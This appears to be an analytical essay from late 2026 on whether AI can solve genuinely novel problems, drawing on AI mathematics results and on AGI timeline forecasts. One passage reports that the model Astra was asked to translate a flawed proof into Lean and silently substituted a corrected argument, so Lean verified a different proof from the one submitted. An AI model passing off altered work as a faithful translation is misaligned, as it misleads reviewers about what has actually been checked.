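Just after the release, mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the 166-page written proof (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). TVP World reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute awards the prize only after a solution has appeared in an approved academic outlet and then withstood a period of scrutiny.

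In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the written proof with the Lean version and found that they were different proofs. At one point the written proof controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in Lean needs five. At another, both the formula and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean has confirmed the theorem but not the written proof, though they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

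They show how this can happen with a school-level example. They gave Astra a flawed proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². They asked Astra to write the same argument in Lean, and it returned a proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted that proof, but the argument they had submitted was still wrong.

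This limits how much Lean can contribute to the question of novelty. A reader looking for new ideas would go to the written proof, which people still need to check. Mathematicians have begun to work on the same problem. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (September 2026) and *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (November 2026) both cite OpenAI's manuscript. Papers like these may eventually clarify which ideas the result needs.

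### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, which it sorted into 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI had given an internal model about 4,000 problems. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, a far simpler method than the one used for Navier–Stokes. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

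If each group settled one problem, the success rate would be about 9%. This is a rough estimate, since a group may cover several problems and some results are only partial progress. OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, and their average difficulty is unknown.

Bloom's list is more informative because he finalized it before the release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that by October 29, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, many of them through OpenAI's release. Two months earlier, Astra had solved five, and all the attempts together had cost over $220,000. The new solutions show that the next system could solve many of the problems on which Astra had failed, although the total of 17 doesn't measure any one model's performance.

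The manuscripts also include progress related to three other Millennium Prize Problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human would get "an instant Fields Medal" for the Riemann result, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. His remark is about the importance of the result, not how new its methods are.

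Many of the proofs, but not all, have Lean versions, and human readers have to check the rest. Readers also need proper citations to judge whether the proofs are original. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports complaints about ten results from Astra that OpenAI released in August. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says that OpenAI now plans to improve its citations and explanations. Until it does, a reader who doesn't recognize an idea in one of the manuscripts can't easily tell whether the model invented it or found it in an obscure paper.

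A new result doesn't always mean that a model has gained a new ability, because sometimes nobody had asked an older model the question. One of the August results settled a long-standing question in algebra by showing that a nonsofic group exists. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a claim that Sol and Fable have since proved this too, in their ordinary chat interfaces. But whoever asked them already knew that a proof existed and what the answer was, and knowing that a problem is solvable helps people choose which one to try.

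### Machine learning and biology

Research outside mathematics can seldom be checked as clearly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

Like First Proof, this test used questions whose answers were known but unpublished, so the agents couldn't look them up. With an open-ended question, the agent must also decide what would count as a convincing answer, whereas in mathematics Lean can check the proof. The failures fit the AGI-lite picture, since there are established methods for writing code and running experiments but not for other parts of research. They fit Mollick's complaint about Fable's judgment equally well. Two papers are too few to choose between these explanations,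 and the original authors may have favored their own approach.

Anthropic had more success with automated researchers working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. In the company's own study, these automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. Reducing a known fault is a definite target, and researchers can measure whether the fault becomes less common. Such work can be valuable even if it only combines known training methods in new ways, so it is best placed at the second degree unless the fixes turn out to involve a new kind of method.

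In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. Enzymes are molecules, mostly proteins, that speed up chemical reactions in living things. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* reports that a group in Copenhagen disputes the credit, saying it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

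If the group is right, some of the important ideas may have reached the model through a conversation, as Buckmaster feared had happened with his work. The discovery would still be new to the public but not to the model, and Claude's part might be no higher than the first or second degree. Settling this would require the full record of what the group told Claude and what Claude contributed afterwards. Without that record, the enzyme discovery is weak evidence for either side of the AGI-lite debate.

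### Does recombination count as novelty?

Gavin Leech judged that AI's mathematics in 2025 was still in-distribution in a broad sense. That judgment also fits the 2026 results that mathematicians have examined most closely. The unit distance proof combines number fields, infinite sequences and a sorting argument, all already published. The Navier–Stokes proof follows years of work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and the proof of problem 548 counts the same thing in two ways.

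But Leech's caveat, that the same is probably true of most human mathematics, matters more now. In 2025 one could expect a system limited to existing techniques to fail at famous open problems. AI mathematics may still be "in-distribution in a broad sense", but it now includes solutions to several of those problems.

In Lean, every proof in FrontierMath Erdős has to reduce to the same logical rules and three standard axioms. At that level, "recombination" covers all of mathematics, including any proof that uses a new concept. To call a proof unoriginal, people have to describe it in larger pieces, such as "the pigeonhole argument of Ellenberg and Venkatesh". They choose these pieces after reading the proof, when its similarities to earlier work are much easier to see.

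People can therefore find both earlier ideas and something new in almost any finished proof. A result can count for or against AGI-lite only if they agree beforehand on the standard for novelty.

Two such standards already exist. One is from Cole Wyeth, who said he would abandon his position if an AI did most of the work on a correct and reasonably interesting mathematics paper. On a plain reading, the unit distance disproof meets this condition, since an AI produced the argument, nine mathematicians confirmed a version of it, and the problem was famous. His standard concerns importance and authorship, so meeting it refutes his claim that language models could not make discoveries but doesn't show that they can invent concepts.

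Bloom set a standard closer to the fourth degree. When he and Adamczewski published the 68 conjectures, they wrote that any solution would, "with high probability", contain important new ideas and not just slight modifications of existing techniques. They allowed that some problems might have surprisingly simple solutions. By the end of October there were 17 solutions to examine. If experts find important new ideas in most of them, AI's weakness at the most novel problems is smaller than supporters of AGI-lite expect. If most resemble the proof of problem 548, then even experts can't tell in advance which problems need new ideas, and a list of open problems is a poor way to test for the fourth degree.

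Solving problems is also only part of research. FrontierMath Erdős gives the model a precise question, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out that in much of mathematics, finding the right question is harder than answering it. They cite Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians who studied the unit distance proof. He says that in his own work, discovering what the crucial lemmas should say is often much harder than proving them. The unit distance model did some of the work Litt describes as harder, since it was given only the conjecture and had to find its own intermediate steps, but the question itself came from Erdős.

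Other people can use a new concept to solve other problems, which may not be true of a single proof. Calculus counts as a fourth-degree invention partly because people used it to state and solve thousands of problems that Newton and Leibniz never considered. A comparable AI result would be a definition or method that mathematicians adopt for problems other than the one it was made for. Mathematicians have had the unit distance proof for about half a year and the October manuscripts for about two months, so it is too early to know whether they will use anything in them for other problems.

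Researchers could get an answer sooner by training a model only on text written before a concept was invented and then giving it the problems that led to the concept. If the training text contained no later hints, a model that arrived at the concept could not have read about it. Removing every hint is difficult because digitized books can include modern introductions. For most concepts invented before the 20th century, there may also be too little text to train a capable model. There would be more text for a recent concept, but it would include more drafts, lectures and near misses by other people, from which the model might piece the concept together. People who invent concepts usually have such near misses to draw on too.

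## What each answer implies for AI forecasts

A system can be weak at a small part of a job and still be unable to do the whole job. As an illustration with invented numbers, take a task of 20 steps, all of which have to go right. Nineteen steps are familiar, and the system gets each of them right 99% of the time. One is unfamiliar, and the system gets it right 40% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is

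0.99¹⁹ × 0.4 ≈ 33%.

If the developer raises the success rate on the familiar steps to 99.9%, the system completes the task 39% of the time. Even a 100% success rate on those steps would give only 40%. If the developer instead raises the success rate on the unfamiliar step to 90%, the system completes the task 74% of the time.

A benchmark that scored each step separately could easily miss this. The original system would average 96% and look nearly finished, although it fails two out of three tasks.

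*Will we have AGI by 2030*, an article by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours (updated October 2026), uses a 20-step hotel booking to illustrate the earlier point that a small gain in reliability can look like a new ability. In that example every step improves at once, which is roughly what people who think AI's abilities rise together expect. If one step stays hard, improving the others does little to help complete the booking.

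Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the odds of a mistake at another. But in real projects, a bad early choice can spoil everything built on it, and a careful worker may notice an error and repair it.

Retries can help a lot if the system can tell when the unfamiliar step has failed. If each try also has an independent 40% chance, five tries raise the success rate to 92% for that step and 76% for the whole task. But 40% could also mean that the system always succeeds at two-fifths of unfamiliar steps and never at the rest, in which case retries add nothing. Astra's attempts at Bloom's conjectures were closer to the second pattern, since it solved two every time and never solved most of the others.

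### Research, jobs and the length of the stage

A person could also do the unfamiliar step and leave the rest to AI. Engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much time this saves. If AI takes over a share *p* of the working time and does that part *s* times as fast, the whole job goes

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. If all 20 steps take equally long and AI does its 19 instantly, the person gets through 20 times as much work. But unfamiliar steps are often the slow ones. If that one step takes up half the time, the limit is a factor of two.

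AI research is the most important case, because faster research could shorten the stage. At the start of 2025, Steve Newman, who writes about AI, described two scenarios in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines*. In the slow one, AI produces none of the conceptual breakthroughs that further progress needs, and it makes the people looking for them only twice as fast. The fast one includes an "awkward intermediate period" in which AI is far better than people at self-contained mathematics and programming problems but can't set a research agenda. This is very close to AGI-lite. Laboratories get through this period because AI lets them run so many experiments that some lead to discoveries by luck. So a system that produces no new ideas might still help people end the stage.

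If AI's weakness at novel problems is only temporary, AI would soon set the research agenda too, and people would no longer slow research down. 80,000 Hours thinks the resulting feedback loop could pack three to five years of progress into less than one. It cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that AI has made programmers at AI companies about twice as productive, and that they would be 20 times as productive in 2028 if the trend continued. But if programming is half of the work, making it 20 times as productive makes research only 1.9 times as fast. A rapid feedback loop therefore requires AI to improve at much more than programming.

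If AI has several unrelated weaknesses, the pace of research depends on which ones slow it down. Poor long-term memory would hamper a months-long project even if every step were routine. A breakthrough in continual learning could therefore speed up research abruptly, even if models got no better at novel problems.

If AI stays weak at novel problems, few occupations would disappear, because almost every job occasionally presents something new. Employment could still fall. Ruthenis expected senior programmers to direct teams of AI models, which would reduce demand for juniors even though AI couldn't do a junior's whole job. If the weakness is only a lag, this arrangement would be temporary, and the senior programmer would have fewer problems to solve each year that the AI can't.

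If AI's main weakness is memory, the novelty of a job is a poor guide to how safe it is from automation. A routine job that depends on years of knowledge about one company's customers might be automated later than an inventive one whose problems fit into a single session, such as some kinds of mathematics. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why AI still can't do some jobs. Most knowledge work involves projects that last weeks or years, coordination with many people, and tasks that are new, poorly defined or ruined by small mistakes.

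A lasting weakness at novel problems could also prolong itself by reducing the money available for research. In 80,000 Hours' strongest case against rapid progress, AI automates the tasks whose results are easy to check and then runs out of new ones. Revenue stops growing, free models catch up with the leading ones, and companies have less to spend on research. 80,000 Hours also expects growth in computing power and research staff to hit limits around 2030. If both points are right, an AGI-lite stage would probably either end within a few years or last a long time, and forecasters should give less weight to durations in between.

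In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, one participant describes how much his forecast depends on such questions. His estimate of the time until superintelligence shifts between decades and less than ten years, depending on which colleagues he has been talking to.

### What the published forecasts measure

Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had described five levels of progress to its staff: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. Reasoners come before innovators, the order AGI-lite requires, but the levels have no dates. The interval between the two was short in mathematics, where an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture 20 months after the company released o1-preview in September 2024.

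In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, so the description fits AGI-lite fairly well. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That implies a gap of only 18 months between the intern and the researcher, but OpenAI chose the target and made the measurements itself.

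Daniel Kokotajlo forecasts a milestone that an AGI-lite system might reach. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Such a system could still depend on people for research ideas.

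The forecasting platform Metaculus has separate questions on partial and full AGI. The table summarizes their criteria. Those for partial AGI come from an early version of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Those for full AGI come from Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question on a play-money prediction market.

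| "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|
| Passes for a person in a conversation test | Does so for two hours, with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
| Scores 90% at working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to | Averages 90% on a broad set of knowledge questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Reaches the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solves 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
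| Explores all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a detailed model car from instructions |

The Metaculus questions on weakly general AI and general AI each require a single integrated system to meet all four criteria. In July 2026, the median forecasts were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for general AI, just over four years apart. By late October, they were September 2027 and November 2030, just over three years apart.

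This interval is a poor measure of an AGI-lite stage. Apart from the conversation tests, nothing in either list clearly requires a system to solve an unfamiliar problem. *Montezuma's Revenge* comes closest, but the game dates from 1984 and guides to it have been available for decades. The model car comes with instructions, so it mostly tests robotics. Slow progress in robotics could therefore delay "general AI" for years after a system had become good at novel problems. The judges in the harder conversation test could pose unfamiliar puzzles, but they don't have to. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* makes a similar complaint, that a rigid model unable to create truly novel capabilities for itself might still qualify.

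Subtracting one median from another is also risky. Metaculus separately asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and the median answer is 28 months. Adding that to the weak AGI median of September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. The questions have different definitions, and only 357 people answered the one about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general AI.

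The medians are also unstable. When Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* opened, the Metaculus date for weakly general AI was October 2025. By June 2026 it had moved to June 2028, and in the autumn it moved earlier again. FutureSearch found that several prominent forecasters pushed their AGI dates later during 2025, but everyone in the group who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

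Khoja's forecast uses the ten-ability score from *A Definition of AGI*. In October 2025 he gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to his and Hiscott's analysis of the last bottlenecks, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

A model could score 95 without getting better at novel problems. GPT-5 got seven of the ten points for on-the-spot reasoning, so a model that was no better at this but perfect at everything else would score 97. But a model with no lasting memory could score at most 90. So Khoja's forecast is largely about continual learning.

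The wide gap in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is more relevant. In spring 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records). It asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, and when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

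| Forecast | Earlier milestone | Later milestone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research intern, September 2026 | AI researcher, March 2028 | 1.5 years |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Weakly general AI, September 2027 | General AI, November 2030 | 3 years |
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI, even odds by 2028 | Full AGI | 3–6 years |
| Superforecasters | Eight-hour software tasks, 2028 | AGI, 2047 | 19 years |
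| Experts | Eight-hour software tasks, 2030 | AGI, 2050 | 20 years |

Inc. Russia reports that Legg raised his odds of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November. The survey dates for AGI assume that it arrives before 2100, so including the chance that it doesn't would make the gaps longer. These gaps show that many forecasters expect strength at well-defined tasks to come long before general competence. They don't show that experts expect two decades of weakness at novel problems, because AI could master all of software and still fail at one other occupation for a reason unrelated to novelty.

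### Predictions that have come due

In a June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that can figure out novel insights. On a plain reading, he was right, and the unit distance disproof is one example. But his standard was low. The chemist's story that Abram Demski passed on would have met it by early 2025, and Altman didn't say whether the system had to find its own question or invent a new concept.

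The same disproof met the condition Wyeth had set 15 months earlier for abandoning his position. He also expected that long chains of reasoning would not work well, which has proved wrong in mathematics. His remark that models couldn't manage a project that would take an average employee a week or a month is harder to grade, because he was describing the models of early 2025 and gave no date by which this would change.

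METR, a research organization, tests AI on programming, AI research and cybersecurity tasks, and measures each task's length by how long it takes human experts. As of September 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, leading models succeeded half the time at tasks of over 16 hours, but they reached 80% reliability only on tasks of about three hours. Ken Griffin, who runs a large hedge fund, said in May that AI agents were doing finance work in hours or days that would usually take people with advanced degrees weeks or months, though no published test supports his account.

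Ruthenis made more predictions than Wyeth, and the results are mixed. In *A Bear Case*, he expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 to bring subtle improvements and meaningless jumps on benchmarks. He was wrong about the models that now have those names, since GPT-6 Astra has solved famous open problems. But he was thinking of models scaled up mainly through pretraining, and RL accounts for much of the recent progress. 80,000 Hours still thinks larger pretraining runs work, and cites Anthropic's Mythos, which was well ahead of the trend.

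Ruthenis also expected reports of AI making discoveries on its own to turn out misleading or cherry-picked. Some did, including Kevin Weil's claim about ten Erdős problems. One of his objections was that scientists had chosen a problem because they already knew a solution was within reach. That objection doesn't apply to the conjectures Bloom selected, so the general prediction has failed, at least in mathematics.

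Ruthenis expected that longer reasoning would not lead to AI solving mathematics, but he didn't define what that would mean. The latest evidence goes against him. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of successful technical checks by November 27, though the Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet recognized the result. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the original Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Ruthenis had warned that his other predictions might fail if AI solved mathematics, though many problems remain open.

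Two of those predictions can't be graded yet. He doubted that RL would generalize far beyond fields where answers are easy to check. 80,000 Hours thinks it has generalized "at least a bit", and METR has found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its collection. He also expected language models to be useful tools in the 2030s but not AGI.

Ruthenis, the pessimist, expected faster progress on one benchmark than the optimist, the 80,000 Hours author. Ruthenis thought models would probably beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025. In August 2025, the 80,000 Hours author expected a score of only 32% by the end of 2026. Astra saturated the test's hardest tier in September 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* similarly found that survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those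 who expected it later. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think they reveal little about general ability, so a good record of predicting benchmark scores is weak evidence for either view.

### Observations that would favor each view

Newman's article also lists signs that AI is on a fast path to AGI, which he defines as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity. If AGI were only a few years away, he expected to see major progress on many of the signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. Two of the signs, rising investment in data centers and the continued release of larger models, don't help much here because they fit any of the views. The table applies some of the other signs to the disagreement about AGI-lite.

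| What to watch | Lasting weakness at novel problems | Short lag | Several unrelated gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks without clear right answers | Progress only where training supplies close examples | The same progress as on checkable tasks, somewhat later | Good results on some and poor on others, whether or not they are new |
| Long projects | Agents stall at the first unfamiliar step | Agents handle longer projects of every kind | Agents stall as information piles up, even in routine work |
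| Careless mistakes | They become rare except on unfamiliar tasks | They become rare everywhere | They persist on some common tasks |
| Adoption in ordinary workplaces | Users have to separate out the familiar parts | AI adapts to a job like a new employee | AI starts well but doesn't improve with months of practice |
| New training methods | A method for learning from very few examples ends the stage | Current methods are enough | Each method closes a different gap |

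To use the table, an observer has to decide in advance which tasks are unfamiliar, for the reason given earlier in discussing distance from the training data. It also matters whether developers have trained for the task, as with the ARC puzzles.

Newman thought reaching AGI within three or four years would take about one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, and he suspected that continual learning would have to be one of them. In October 2026, 80,000 Hours still listed the inability to learn from small amounts of data or keep updating after training among the biggest weaknesses of current systems.

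Theoretical physics may be an early test of whether AI's success in mathematics carries over to other fields. 80,000 Hours expects AI to solve more open problems in theoretical physics in the next year or two. Inc. Russia describes two recent proposals that physicists developed with Astra, one on the mathematics of quantum gravity and the other on putting the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points in space and time. Other physicists still have to assess the gravity proposal, and the physicist behind the grid proposal says it needs more work before anyone can use it. If such proposals hold up, how much the physicists themselves contributed will matter as much for this question as the results do.

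Forecasting itself is a smaller test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that specialized AI systems now equal or beat the best people at ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional questions require much the same knowledge but take a less familiar form. Experts who spoke to the blog's author expected AI to get better at them gradually, and plan to have a new benchmark within a few months. If AI catches up on that benchmark without special training, that would be evidence for a short lag, though only on slightly novel problems.
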